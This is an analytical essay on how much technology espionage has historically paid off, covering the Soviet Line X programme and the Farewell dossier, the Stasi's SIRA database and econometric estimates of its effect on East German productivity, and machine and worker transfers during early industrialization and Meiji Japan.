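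The French gave Vetrov the code name Farewell. President François Mitterrand told Ronald Reagan about him in July 1981, and the French then gave the papers to the CIA. Around January 1982, Vetrov stabbed a fellow KGB officer to death in a Moscow park. Soviet investigators discovered his espionage, and the authorities executed him in 1983.

Weiss (1996) reports in *Duping the Soviets* that Vetrov supplied 4,000 documents, which named more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and included more than 100 leads to people they had recruited. Weiss read the material as an economist on the US National Security Council staff, but he was writing about fifteen years later. Oleson, who relies on later accounts, gives 250 officers and 4,000 pages, which might be only a few hundred documents.

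The Pentagon's white paper made many of the figures public in September 1985. The CIA probably wrote it. Robert Gates, the agency's deputy director for intelligence, wrote in covering letters filed as *LETTER TO (SANITIZED) FROM ROBERT M. GATES* (1985) that the paper did not identify the organisation that prepared it, and that "you may find the graphics and style familiar".

A panel that reviewed American export controls in 1987 confirmed in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* that the Farewell papers had contributed to the white paper. Weiss and the white paper are therefore not independent sources, so agreement between them adds little evidence. Like the Pentagon, the panel warned that Soviet officials may have inflated their successes.

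### One third or three quarters?

The three accounts give different figures for how many requests the collectors met:

| Account | Share met | Collectors covered | Period | Counted as met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of the Secretary of Defense | About one third | All | Each year | In full or in part |
| National Academies | 50 percent | All | 1976–80 | In full |
| Weiss | Two thirds to three quarters | Line X | Since 1970 | Not defined |

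The figures are less contradictory than they look, because the 3,000 to 5,000 requests the VPK issued each year included old ones that it had amended or approved again. A request that went unmet for two years and was met in the third would count as two failures and one success in the annual figures, but as a single success over the whole period.

If collectors meet a third of the outstanding requests each year and carry over the rest, they will have met 33 percent of a given year's new requests after one year, 56 percent after two and 70 percent after three. If the same number of new requests arrives each year of a five-year plan, they will have met about 65 percent of the total by the end. This is close to Weiss's range, and a stricter count that excluded partial successes could easily lower it to 50 percent.

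Line X may also have done better than the other collectors. Nobody can check this without the original papers, but carrying requests over from one year to the next is enough to explain most of the difference. The annual rate is in one way more useful for estimating acceleration, because a document that arrives three years late may not help the project that needed it.

More than 3,500 requests were fully met in 1976–80. The Soviets judged only 5 to 10 percent of these, or about 175 to 350, to be the most significant for military research. Counting all the met requests gives a radar design the same weight as a minor component.

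### What the reported savings measured

Ministries had reasons to ask for Western technology even when they could have managed without it. Hanson, in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, explains that Soviet enterprises preferred foreign suppliers because domestic ones delivered late and had poor quality control. Cost was not a constraint once the planners had approved a purchase. Hanson is describing ordinary imports, but a design bureau that asked for stolen hardware was in a similar position, since the VPK paid. The number of VPK requests grew by about 15 percent a year. The Pentagon thought this showed that Soviet industry still depended on the West and that collectors were becoming more successful. The number may also have grown because requests cost the ministries little.

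The claim that virtually every Soviet military research project benefited from Western material is also weaker than it sounds. Soviet rules required officials to compare every major project with the best Western technology before approving it, and designers to repeat the comparison at later stages. Almost any project would therefore have had some use for Western documents, whether or not the documents changed the result.

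The ministries reported saving 1.4 billion roubles in 1976–80. A purchasing fund of half a billion roubles a year would have come to 2.5 billion over the same period. The comparison is rough, because the VPK may not have spent the whole fund, the savings covered only some of the acquisitions, and the ministries counted each saving only in the year they acquired the item. But it suggests that the Soviets were paying mainly for better weapons rather than to save on researchers' salaries. The roubles saved don't measure how much the weapons improved.

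Many of the savings were also forecasts. The Soviets reported savings of about 400 million roubles for 1980, mostly in long-term research on weapons planned for the late 1980s and early 1990s. The ministries could not yet know whether these weapons would be finished on time, or at all. The Pentagon reported that Western material had shortened research by up to two years for advanced projects and up to five for projects at an early stage. Early projects have more years to save, but estimates of those savings are more speculative because most of the testing and factory work still lies ahead.

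Some acquisitions were valuable even though they did not speed up the development of any Soviet technology, so years saved are a poor measure of their benefit. Documents on American fighters, for example, helped the Soviets write specifications for equipment to counter the F-14 and F-18. Soviet engineers could have built a radar without spies, but they could not have worked out exactly how an American one operated through their own research alone.

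Fulfilling a request did not by itself give the Soviet military a capability it could field. The National Academies panel found that intelligence agencies could only rarely be fairly certain that Western dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, had contributed substantially to Soviet military developments. It noted that American companies needed considerable time to reproduce a product at a foreign subsidiary, even with complete access to the manufacturing details and equipment. A spy who delivered a few samples gave Soviet factories much less to work with. The panel made an exception for machines that make other products, such as precision grinders for ball bearings, which the Soviets had bought legally.

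The VPK's totals also overstate the contribution of espionage, even if every saving in them was real, because some of the information was openly available. According to an assessment quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*, Soviet spies got their information largely from open sources. NASA documents were the most important unclassified source on aerospace, and Soviet engineers used them in designing their own space shuttle. The Soviets also identified at least 35 scientific conferences as likely sources of useful data. Soviet scientists could have read the papers and attended many of the conferences without the KGB.

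### The computing gap

Electronics received more Western hardware than any other industry, and it is the hardest test of the programme's success. The Pentagon estimated that the Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985. It attributed most of this gain to production equipment. The Soviets had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces, some legally. If the estimate is right, the largest acceleration that the white paper reported came from machines and had little to do with stolen documents.

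Weiss reports a much bleaker figure from Roald Sagdeev, Mikhail Gorbachev's former science adviser, who wrote in 1994 that the Soviets had trailed Western standards in computers and microelectronics by 15 years. The clearest sign was that the country had no supercomputer of its own. Line X had not obtained the designs for one, and Soviet computer scientists could not build one by themselves.

The two estimates cannot both be right if they measure the same thing. A lag grows by at most one year per year, unless the trailing country loses capabilities it already had. Even if Soviet microelectronics had stopped advancing in September 1985, a lag of 6 years would have grown to only about 12 by the time the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The Pentagon may have been comparing the best chips each side could make while Sagdeev was also thinking about complete computers, or one of them may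 have been wrong. The National Academies panel put the Soviet Union 5 to 10 years behind in most dual-use technologies and saw no sign that it was catching up.

The spying may have helped the Soviets despite their 15-year lag. Weiss thought they were already more than a decade behind in the early 1970s, so they had nearly kept pace with a very fast-moving field. Without Western material they might have fallen much further behind. A secret American intelligence estimate, parts of which appear in the CIA's *DECLASSIFICATION REVIEW OF NIE 11-12-83, VOLUMES I AND II*, called Western technology a major factor in Soviet advances in microelectronics and computers.

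On the other hand, the National Academies panel suspected that dependence on Western technology, which was often outdated by the time the Soviets used it, had maintained or even widened the lag. Either way, collectors met most of their requests for years without bringing Soviet computing level with the West.

### Expulsions and export controls

The Farewell papers named the people Western governments needed to expel. The CIA sent its deputy director to Europe to warn allied governments, and in 1983 alone 25 countries expelled 141 Soviet officials, many of whom held trade-related posts. According to Weiss, the West expelled or exposed about 200 intelligence officers and their sources, and Line X's operations in Europe collapsed.

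Weiss also says that Soviet technology collection never recovered, which is harder to accept. He concedes that some military intelligence officers escaped exposure, and the GRU had been collecting more than the KGB for several important ministries. Two years after the mass expulsions, the Pentagon still said that the programme was expanding and that smuggling through Asia was growing. However, some of the Pentagon's figures predate the expulsions, so they do not show how well the GRU made up for the KGB's losses.

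It is hard to tell from the effects of the expulsions how much Line X had been worth. Soviet projects that depended on it should have slowed down afterwards, but other changes at the same time could also have slowed them. Western governments tightened export controls, chips became harder to copy, and a fall in oil prices in 1986 reduced Soviet export earnings.

Western governments coordinated their export controls through CoCom, a committee founded in 1949 whose members were Japan and the NATO countries except Iceland. According to Hanson, companies in member countries could not sell communist countries anything on CoCom's munitions or atomic lists. A third list covered dual-use goods, which the committee considered case by case. By 1985 the British version of this list ran to 62 closely printed pages, about 40 of them on electronics, computing and telecommunications. By then the committee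 was reviewing about 100 proposed deals a week.

Export controls could also increase the demand for espionage. In 1974 President Nixon banned the sale of the most powerful American computers to communist countries, after a study that Weiss had led. Weiss later wrote that Soviet engineers then had to design their own computers, with Line X supplying what they could not develop. The Soviets also bought hundreds of tons of silicon for making chips legally before 1980, and when Western governments restricted the trade, they kept buying it through smugglers.

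After Farewell, CoCom added items to its lists and Western governments strengthened customs enforcement. But the National Academies panel noted that controlled goods made up about the same share of Soviet acquisitions in 1981–85 as in 1976–80, when controls were looser. That comparison leaves out the goods the new controls stopped, so it doesn't show that they failed. The panel's more serious objection was that espionage appeared to be the most damaging channel and that export controls could do little about it.

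### Altered products and the Siberian pipeline

In January 1982 Weiss suggested to William Casey, the director of the CIA, that the United States respond differently. The Farewell papers listed what Line X still wanted, so the United States could supply altered versions of those products that would seem genuine at first and fail later. Casey liked the idea, and the CIA carried it out with the Defense Department and the FBI. American companies helped prepare the goods.

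Weiss writes that altered chips got into Soviet military equipment, that the Soviets installed flawed turbines on a gas pipeline, and that defective plans disrupted production at chemical plants and a tractor factory. The Pentagon contributed misleading information about stealth aircraft and space defence. Weiss believed the operation would succeed even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would then distrust everything Line X had collected. But he also says they never detected it, in which case that distrust would not have arisen. He doesn't say how many failures there were or what they cost, and he had a reason to remember the operation as a success because he had proposed it.

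The most famous claim about the operation dates from February 2004, when the columnist William Safire wrote in The New York Times that CIA computer sabotage had caused "a huge explosion in Siberia". Intel Today's *The FAREWELL DOSSIER* (2016) reproduces the passage. Other writers have since repeated the story, usually giving altered pipeline control software as the cause.

There are good reasons to doubt the story of the pipeline explosion. Weiss's 1996 article mentions turbines on a pipeline but neither software nor an explosion, although he was listing the operation's successes and a huge explosion would have been the most spectacular of them. Secrecy may have kept him from mentioning it, but he was evidently free to disclose that the United States had sabotaged a pipeline. Oleson notes that Safire and Weiss had known each other in government, and Oleson's account of the altered products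 draws on Safire's column and on later writers, one of them a friend of Weiss. Several retellings may therefore go back to the same small group of Americans. Soviet accident records, satellite images or testimony from pipeline workers would be much better evidence than another retelling.

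## East German espionage in productivity statistics

The KGB's accounts show what Soviet ministries claimed to have saved, but they can't be used to work out how Soviet industry would have done without spies. East Germany left better evidence, because its foreign intelligence service kept a database of the technical material that its informants sent from the West. Glitz and Meyersson compared this database with the productivity of East and West German industries and found that theft had significantly narrowed the productivity gap between them. But the historian Kristie Macrakis, who worked from the Stasi's files, judged the programme a failure.

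### The Stasi's programme and its database

The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, the HVA, dated from 1951. By the end of 1988, its Sector for Science and Technology had about 260 full-time staff. One department collected material on energy, biology and chemistry, another on electronics, and a third on machine building and goods under Western embargo. A fourth evaluated the material collected.

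Most of the informants were salaried men in mid-ranking jobs, often engineers. Peter Köhler, for example, worked for the American chip maker Texas Instruments. Before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, the Stasi could hide its agents among ordinary migrants to the West. Afterwards it relied more on recruiting West Germans, especially at universities. East German companies submitted wish lists, much as Soviet design bureaus did. The optics and electronics company Carl Zeiss Jena worked so closely with the Stasi that the Stasi had a branch office on its premises.

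The database, called SIRA, survived the end of East Germany only by luck. It lists 189,725 scientific and technical items that arrived between 1968 and 1989, with the date, the source's code name and keywords describing the content. Almost 3,000 informants supplied them, but the median informant sent only four. The most prolific, "Froebel", worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344.

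### Matching items to industries

Comparable economic data exist for 16 industries, so Glitz and Meyersson had to match each item to those industries. They took the 2,000 most common keywords and assigned 55 percent of them to at least one of the 16. An item counted once for every industry that its keywords matched. For example, one item had seven keywords, including "microelectronics", "plasma physics" and "crystal growing", and counted once for electronics and once for chemicals.

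This procedure matched 151,627 items and left out about a fifth. For example, an item on bucket-wheel excavators was excluded because "excavator" was too rare to be among the 2,000 keywords. Electronics, which included computers and office machines, received 100,279 items, three times as many as chemicals, the second-largest category.

### Total factor productivity

To calculate total factor productivity (TFP), the output that labour and capital do not explain, the study assumed that each industry follows a standard formula:

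Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is the number of workers, and A is TFP. α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital. If it is one third, 1 percent more capital per worker raises output per worker by about a third of a percent. A rise in A means the same workers and machines produce more.

In the 2017 version of the study, output per worker in the average East German industry grew by about 9 percent over three years. Additional capital accounted for 4.4 percentage points of this, leaving 4.6 points of growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Because economists calculate TFP as a remainder, it also includes any errors in the figures for output, workers and capital.

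### The estimating equation

In simplified form, the equation for each industry and period is:

Δgap = ρ × (S/Y) + η × P − θ × gap + λ + π + ε

| Term | Meaning | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Δgap | Change over the next three years in the logarithm of West German TFP divided by East German TFP | – |
| S/Y | Items received over the previous three years per million euros of East German output | ρ = −0.052 |
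| P | West German patent applications per million euros of output, minus the East German figure | η = −0.038 |
| gap | Size of the TFP gap at the start | θ = 0.564 |
| λ | The industry's usual rate of widening or narrowing | One per industry |
| π | Changes common to all industries at the time | One per period |
| ε | Everything else | – |

A change of 0.01 in the logarithm is a change of about 1 percent in the ratio. The negative ρ means the gap tended to shrink after more information arrived. Patents are a proxy for ordinary research, for which no consistent figures exist. Their estimated effect is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The positive θ means East German industries caught up faster when they were further behind.

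Because λ removes each industry's usual trend, the estimate depends on whether an industry's gap narrowed more than usual after unusually many items arrived, not on comparisons between industries such as electronics and leather goods.

Glitz and Meyersson's main published estimate is that a one-standard-deviation increase in information, about 1.4 items per million euros of output, reduced the log TFP gap by 7.3 percentage points (1.4 × 0.052). But most of that standard deviation reflects differences between industries. Their online appendix shows that the standard deviation within a single industry was never above 1.0, and in electronics it was 0.6. A typical change in electronics would therefore have changed the gap by about 3 percentage points.

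### Instruments and placebo tests

The Stasi did not choose its targets at random, which could bias the estimated effect of espionage. The estimate would be too high if the Stasi sent spies into industries that were about to catch up anyway, and too low if it concentrated on industries that were about to fall behind. A burst of West German invention could also hide some of the benefit by widening the productivity gap while giving spies more to steal.

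Economists handle this kind of problem by finding an instrument, which here means something that changed how much information arrived but had no other connection with productivity growth. Glitz and Meyersson used two instruments, both based on informants.

The first instrument relies on informants who were already active in 1970, so the Stasi could not have placed them in response to priorities that emerged in, say, 1980. The economists held constant each informant's share of the material and its division among industries, then predicted later deliveries from the total these informants sent. The published estimate of ρ with this instrument is −0.072.

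The other instrument uses productive informants who stopped reporting. They might have retired, lost their jobs or been close to exposure, reasons mostly unrelated to East German economic policy. When such informants left an industry, East Germany received fewer items from it. This instrument gives an estimate of −0.120, more than twice the size of the main estimate. It would be too large if West German counterintelligence had worked hardest in the industries that were about to advance fastest, but the economists found no evidence of this.

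Both estimates are larger than the main one, so there is no sign that the Stasi's choice of targets inflated the result, but they are imprecise. After a correction for the small number of industries, an estimate at least as large as either would appear about 15 percent of the time even if espionage had no effect, compared with about 1 percent for the main estimate.

The placebo tests replaced East Germany with 18 other developed countries that did not receive the Stasi's material. If West German industries had happened to slow down whenever the Stasi collected more, the gap between West Germany and these countries would have narrowed too. For the 18 countries together, the estimate was −0.015 and statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with −0.038 for East Germany in the same kind of test. Only Luxembourg's result was significant at the 10 percent level, and one or two out of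 18 should be by chance. Some of the individual estimates are too imprecise to be very informative. For example, the estimate for the United States was larger than East Germany's but had a very wide margin of error.

### Which items and industries mattered

From 1980 the Stasi graded items for quality, and it rated 2.8 percent of them "very valuable". In the 2017 paper, a "very valuable" item had an estimated effect about 70 times that of an average item, while items graded "valuable" or "average" had no detectable effect. This fits the Soviet ministries' view that only a small share of what they received was really significant.

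The grades are not entirely reliable, though. Low-rated items also appeared to help more than average ones, and the economists had to fill in many missing grades from each informant's other material. The results are reasonable evidence that a few items provided most of the benefit, but they don't show that the Stasi could rank the rest.

Information also seemed to help more in industries where East German productivity was already close to West Germany's. When Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the size of the initial productivity gap, the estimated effect per item was −0.388 in the group with the smallest gap and −0.032, indistinguishable from zero, in the group with the largest. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries could make better use of what they received, an idea known as absorptive capacity.

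Diminishing returns could produce the same pattern. In the published data, the four industries closest to or above the West German productivity level were energy and water, oil refining, mining, and food, and these also received the fewest items for their size. Perhaps each item raised productivity more there because the Stasi had sent so few. That possibility weakens the result as evidence for absorptive capacity.

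Electronics was the Stasi's main target, but East Germany kept falling further behind West Germany in the industry. In the 2017 paper, West German TFP in electronics was 4.8 times the East German level in 1972 and 5.2 times in 1989. The economists estimated that without espionage the 1989 ratio would have been 6.6. That estimate is probably too high, because their simulation assumed that each item of information had the same effect in every industry. Electronics had the fourth-widest gap of the 16 industries, and their results suggest that each item had less effect in industries that far behind.

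### Displacement of domestic research

The published estimates imply that an industry later filed about one fewer patent application for every seven additional items it received. This is the evidence that theft displaced East Germany's own research, and the effect is plausible because a company that could order a Western design had less reason to develop its own. The Stasi claimed to have saved the economy about 75 million marks in research spending.

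But patents are an imperfect measure of research. An engineer who adapts a Western design may work as hard as one who invents something, yet have nothing new to patent. Some of the fall in applications may reflect a change in what engineers worked on rather than a loss of skill.

### Why the headline figure doubled

According to the 2017 working paper, the average gap between the two Germanies would have been 6.3 percentage points larger without espionage. According to the published article, the East-to-West TFP ratio would have been 13.3 percent lower. Converting the first figure into the form of the second shows how far they differ:

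1. The log gap in 1989 was 1.06. West German TFP was therefore e^1.06, or 2.89, times the East German level.
2. Without espionage, the log gap would have been 0.061 larger, or 1.121. West German TFP would then have been 3.07 times the East German level.
3. Dividing 3.07 by 2.89 gives 1.063, so the 6.3 is really a percentage increase in the West-to-East ratio.
4. East German TFP would have fallen from 34.6 to 32.6 percent of the West German level, which makes the East-to-West ratio 5.9 percent lower.

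On a comparable basis, the estimate more than doubled, from 5.9 percent in 2017 to 13.3 percent in 2020. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) says that spying kept East German productivity about 15 percent higher. This is the same result as the published 13.3 percent, because productivity that would have been 13.3 percent lower without spying was 15.3 percent higher with it (1 / 0.867 = 1.153).

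The main estimate of ρ hardly changed between the versions, from −0.049 to −0.052. Most of the increase probably comes from how the economists simulated an East Germany without spies. In 2017 they used a much smaller effect per item, 0.027, which came from a separate equation for East German productivity growth. A version between the two gave a gap 9.5 percent bigger, according to *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary by the Barcelona School of Economics. The 13.3 percent figure is therefore sensitive to reasonable changes in method.

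### Threats to the estimate

East German statistics may be unreliable because the ruling party used them for propaganda. The productivity figures come from the economist Gerhard Heske, who worked from confidential internal data that officials had less reason to manipulate. To convert East German marks into euros, he used goods priced in both German currencies around the monetary union of July 1990. If his conversion overstated an industry's output by 20 percent every year, the error would not matter, because the study uses changes in productivity. Errors that grew over time would matter more. For example, if statisticians exaggerated the quality of each new computer, productivity would seem to rise fastest in the industry with the most spying.

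Physical quantities avoid that problem. A chart from the article, reproduced by the American Economic Association, shows East German output of small computers and of polyester moving closely with the number of reports on each. But planners may have ordered more computers and more reports on computers together, so the chart doesn't show whether the reports raised output. Glitz and Meyersson also tested exports of 86 products. Exports rose with espionage, but not by enough to rule out chance.

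The crude keyword matching probably did not create the result. When the economists divided each item among industries in proportion to its keywords, the 2017 estimate grew in magnitude from −0.049 to −0.086. A machine-learning classifier that used all the keywords gave −0.046, although it put only 71 percent of test items in the right industry.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on how the study scales information. The estimate remains significant when the economists divide the number of items by the industry's output three years earlier or in 1970. It is smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero when they divide by the number of workers or use the raw count, and it also loses significance when they measure changes over five years. These checks, all reported in the appendix, make the direction of the effect more believable than its size.

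The study controls for official imports but cannot easily account for smuggled equipment, which trade statistics leave out. If the Stasi obtained a chip-making machine and its manuals together, the estimate would attribute the machine's effect on productivity to the manuals. This error would matter less for judging espionage as a whole, since covertly buying an embargoed machine is also espionage. But it could make stolen information look more valuable than it was, and the Pentagon had attributed most Soviet progress in microelectronics to production equipment.

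### Macrakis and the megabit chip

According to Glitz and Meyersson, Macrakis argued in *Seduced by Secrets* (2008) that the Stasi's technical espionage ultimately failed. In her account, the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness science needs, and East Germany's own innovation suffered as the state put more and more resources into stealing technology.

The one-megabit memory chip is a good test of her argument. In the 1970s, East German leaders decided to make the country a world leader in computing and put large sums into microchips. On 27 November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of the chip. The material was due in 1987, but the deliveries that Macrakis traced in SIRA came in 1988. In May, an informant called "Zelter" supplied information on making highly integrated circuits, and a memory chip followed in June. In September, "Joker"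 obtained the technology for the megabit chip. These deliveries only partly met the request.

The espionage was impressive, but the material arrived late for a product whose value depended on keeping up with a fast-moving industry. The Berlin Wall fell little more than a year after Joker's delivery. Samples and documents alone also could not give Zeiss the production experience of a Western chip maker.

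The study can neither confirm nor refute Macrakis's conclusion about the chip, because the chip deliveries came too late to affect its estimate. Its last observation relates items received in 1984–86 to productivity growth in 1986–89, so it also excludes all of the roughly 29,000 items that arrived in 1987 and 1988.

The two accounts are compatible on most points. Macrakis measured the programme against East Germany's ambition to become an innovative, world-class producer, while the economists compared the country with an estimate of how it would have done without spies. The electronics figures fit both accounts, since the industry fell further behind but would probably have fallen even further without the thefts. Macrakis and the economists also both found that espionage displaced domestic research.

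They would really conflict if Macrakis is right that this displacement did more harm than the stolen material did good. The economists' simulation counts against this. In it, East German companies can file more patents without espionage, but the extra patents offset only about a quarter of the lost productivity. However, the simulation relies on an estimate of how much patents raised East German productivity, and that estimate is indistinguishable from zero. It also ends in 1989, so it leaves out any later harm from neglecting research. The study is fairly good evidence that espionage raised productivity while it lasted, but it doesn't establish whether East Germany would have been better off in the long run with more researchers and fewer spies.

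### Did espionage pay better than research?

ITIF (2020) reported that the Stasi's programme returned more than 500 to 1, creating €5.8 billion of benefits from €11 million of spending. The spending figure appears to be the HVA's operating budget for a single year. Its last head, Werner Grossmann, told a parliamentary committee that the budget was about 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million Deutsche Marks at the end of the 1980s. The total comes to almost exactly €11 million when converted at the unofficial exchange rate and adjusted for inflation.

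The ratio therefore compares one year's spending with output built up from nearly two decades of theft. The operating budget also probably excludes many staff salaries, and it certainly excludes what East German factories spent on using the material. On the other hand, only part of the budget went on technology, because the HVA also spied on politicians and armies.

The benefits are just as uncertain. Horst Vogel, who ran the Sector for Science and Technology for many years, put them at more than 1.5 billion East German marks a year by the end of the 1980s. The 2017 paper's estimate was 7.3 billion Deutsche Marks, about 20 times as much at the unofficial exchange rate. The economists' higher figure is surprising because spy agencies have good reason to exaggerate. Vogel may have counted only reported uses, or the economists may have credited espionage with gains that had other causes.

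Even a correct ratio would not show that spying was a better use of money than research. That would require an estimate of what the same money would have produced in East German laboratories, and the study's patent results are too imprecise for that. ITIF later claimed nearly the opposite in a commentary, that covert efforts produced fewer breakthroughs than direct research. The study does not support that either, because it measured productivity and patent applications, not breakthroughs.

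## Smuggled machines and skilled workers in early industrialization

The East German data cannot show whether stolen documents, smuggled machines or experienced people mattered most, because the three often arrived together. They more often travelled separately during early industrialization. Britain led the shift to machine production that began in the late eighteenth century, and it used laws to try to keep skilled workers, machines and drawings at home. Foreigners obtained all three anyway, but the drawings and machines were often of little use until someone arrived who had worked with them. Japan may be a partial exception, because its government translated Western technical knowledge into Japanese on a scale no other poor country attempted at the time.

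### Britain's bans

In 1719 Parliament made it a crime to entice British artisans to work abroad. A recruiter faced a fine of up to £100 and three months in prison for a first offence. In 1750 Parliament raised the fine to £500 per worker and banned the export of tools for making wool and silk. It extended the ban to cotton and linen machinery in 1774, to models and plans in 1781, and to the metal industries in the mid-1780s.

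The Gazette, the government's official newspaper, printed summaries of these laws for people who might not know the penalties. A ship's captain who knowingly let banned tools aboard forfeited £100. A customs officer who knowingly let them through paid the same and lost his job. The Gazette promised half the proceeds from the sale of seized tools to the officer who seized them.

In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found that the bans on machinery exports and artisan emigration became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, based on the records of the Board of Trade, which helped coordinate them. Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance for it, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of Jeremy's article. Skilled workers were even harder to stop, because an artisan could carry designs in his memory, where an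 officer searching his trunk for drawings would not find them.

Parliament lifted the ban on artisans emigrating in 1824, the year a select committee reported on it. That made the ban on exporting machinery difficult to defend. According to Hansard, an MP argued in a February 1825 debate that there was no reason to keep machines at home when artisans were free to build them abroad. The Board of Trade then licensed the export of some machines, and Parliament repealed the remaining restrictions in 1843.

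British manufacturers had opposing interests in the ban on exporting machinery. Machine makers wanted foreign customers, so they had a reason to call the ban useless, while mill owners had a reason to exaggerate the danger of lifting it. The mathematician Charles Babbage called the ban a sacrifice of the machine makers' interests in *On the Exportation of Machinery*, a chapter of his 1832 book on manufacturing.

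### Four transfers compared

| Transfer | What moved | Time until production |
|---|---|---|
| John Lombe, Italian silk machines, 1710s | Drawings, and a man who had seen the machines at work | About four years after his return |
| French state recruitment, from the 1750s | Workers, tools and samples | About a year for a cotton works, two decades for iron smelted with coke |
| Samuel Slater, cotton spinning, 1789 | One trained worker, without drawings | About a year after his arrival |
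| Francis Cabot Lowell, power loom, 1812 | A visitor's memory of the machines | About two years after his return |

Only the French programme was espionage for a state. The other three were private ventures, but they show equally well what a recipient needs.

Italian mills had long used water power to throw silk, which means twisting the raw fibres into strong thread. The Italian engineer Vittorio Zonca published an engraving of such a mill in 1607, and the Bodleian Library in Oxford had a copy of his book by about 1620, but nobody in England built a successful one for another century. An attempt in Derby in 1704 with Dutch machines failed. John Lombe then went to Italy, studied the machines and came back with drawings around 1717, and his half-brother Thomas had a large mill running in Derby by about 1721. The published engraving clearly wasn't enough to build a working mill, and Lombe's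 own observation may not have been either, since some accounts say that Italian workers came back with him. English investors may also have lacked a strong reason to try earlier, which would make the century's delay a poor measure of how much Lombe's trip contributed.

France systematically recruited skilled workers from Britain. John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who had supported the exiled Stuart kings, worked for the French trade office for several decades. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* says he investigated English methods, obtained tools and samples, and enticed experienced workmen to France. He ran a royal cotton works at Rouen that opened in 1752, soon after a secret recruiting trip. John Harris's *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* describes how France kept bringing in key British workers and machines despite the 1719 Act.

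Iron technology was much harder for the French to copy than cotton technology. Gabriel Jars, whom the French government sent to inspect British mines and ironworks in 1764, wrote detailed reports and ran a trial of smelting iron with coke, a fuel made from coal, in 1769. Regular production began only in 1785, at Le Creusot, after the British ironmaster William Wilkinson had come to help. Harris's *Essays in Industry and Technology in the Eighteenth Century* treats coal-based technology as the basis of British industrial leadership and examines how workmen's skills affected its spread. Furnace workers judged heat and timing largely by eye, a skill that a report could not teach. However, France also had less reason to switch fuels because it had more wood than Britain.

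American promoters wanted people as well as machines. The historian Doron Ben-Atar, quoted by Glitz and Meyersson, wrote in 2004 that American spies in Britain looked for skilled workers who could run and maintain the machines. In 1787 Tench Coxe, later a senior Treasury official, sent an agent to England for models of Richard Arkwright's cotton-spinning machines, but the British authorities seized them. In 1791 Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary, openly recommended rewards for people who introduced foreign improvements.

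Samuel Slater had been an apprentice in an English cotton mill. *The World Changing Technology of Textiles* says he "illicitly exported his knowledge" in 1789, when he was 21. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already owned spinning machines that local mechanics had based on Arkwright's design, but they did not work properly. Slater rebuilt them with local craftsmen and had them spinning by water power in December 1790. Brown already had money, machines and mechanics, so he fairly clearly lacked someone who knew how a working mill ran.

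Lowell is the best evidence that a recipient can sometimes do without a trained worker. He was a Boston merchant who toured British textile mills between 1810 and 1812 and had never worked in one. After he came home, he and a skilled mechanic, Paul Moody, developed a power loom that was running at Waltham, Massachusetts, by the end of 1814. But American mechanics had been building textile machines for more than twenty years by then, and Moody could work out details that Lowell had not seen or could not remember. Such a visit would have been of little use to Brown in 1789, before the United States had built up this absorptive capacity.

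A mill could have working machines and still be inefficient. For *Technology adoption and productivity growth* (2024), Juhász, Squicciarini and Voigtländer collected records of individual French factories from the early decades of mechanised cotton spinning. Productivity was low at first and varied widely between mills, because owners had to learn by trial and error how to organise work around the machines. Productivity later grew quickly as better methods spread and new mills adopted them. A thief who had stolen a perfect spinning machine in 1800 would still have had to go through this learning, although hiring an experienced British mill manager might have shortened it.

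### Japan's technical books

Japan after the Meiji Restoration of 1868 is the best place to look for evidence that written instructions can replace experienced people, because its new government was determined to absorb Western knowledge. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages for books on subjects such as industry, technology and agriculture. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian, and only 71 were in Arabic.

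Japanese translators at first lacked words for the things they had to describe. Government scholars coined new ones from Chinese characters, such as *denshin*, "electric message", for the telegraph, and published dictionaries in 1862 and 1871 so that all translators would use the same terms. Of the translators of technical books who could be traced, 74 percent worked for the government. The national library held 706 technical books in Japanese in 1880 and 2,823 in 1890. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of Japan's exports until 1883 and around 60 percent from the mid-1890s.

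Many other things were changing in Japan, so the economists tested whether exports grew fastest in the industries with the most to learn from British technology. They measured this by comparing the vocabulary of each industry's English technical manuals with that of British patent summaries from 1780 to 1852. If Bⱼ is the weight of word j in the patents and Mⱼ its weight in the manuals, the industry's score is:

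score = Σ BⱼMⱼ / (√ΣBⱼ² × √ΣMⱼ²)

The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions. Suppose the only words are "spindle", "engine" and "hearth", with weights of 3, 4 and 0 in the patents, 4, 3 and 0 in a yarn manual, and 0, 3 and 4 in a charcoal manual. The yarn manual would score 0.96 and the charcoal manual 0.48. Real texts have far larger vocabularies and much lower scores, from about 0.15 for textile yarn to less than 0.01 for lead.

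Across 71 Japanese industries, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster between the early 1880s and 1905–10 for each standard deviation increase in an industry's score. Productivity, which the economists inferred from trade patterns, grew 1.2 points a year faster. In other regions, the relationship was slightly negative on average. The timing is also consistent with the books having helped. Exports from high-scoring Japanese industries grew more slowly than those from other industries from 1875 to 1880, before most of the books existed, but significantly faster over the full period from 1875 to 1895.

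The effect was smaller in Europe. High-scoring industries did better in regions that spoke one of the four main technical languages than in regions without many technical books, but combining the published coefficients leaves a net effect of only about 0.8 points a year (7.8 minus 7.0). The economists suggest that Japan gained more because it had more to learn. That is plausible, but the large effect still comes from a single country, and even there the score accounts for only about 11 percent of the variation in export growth between industries.

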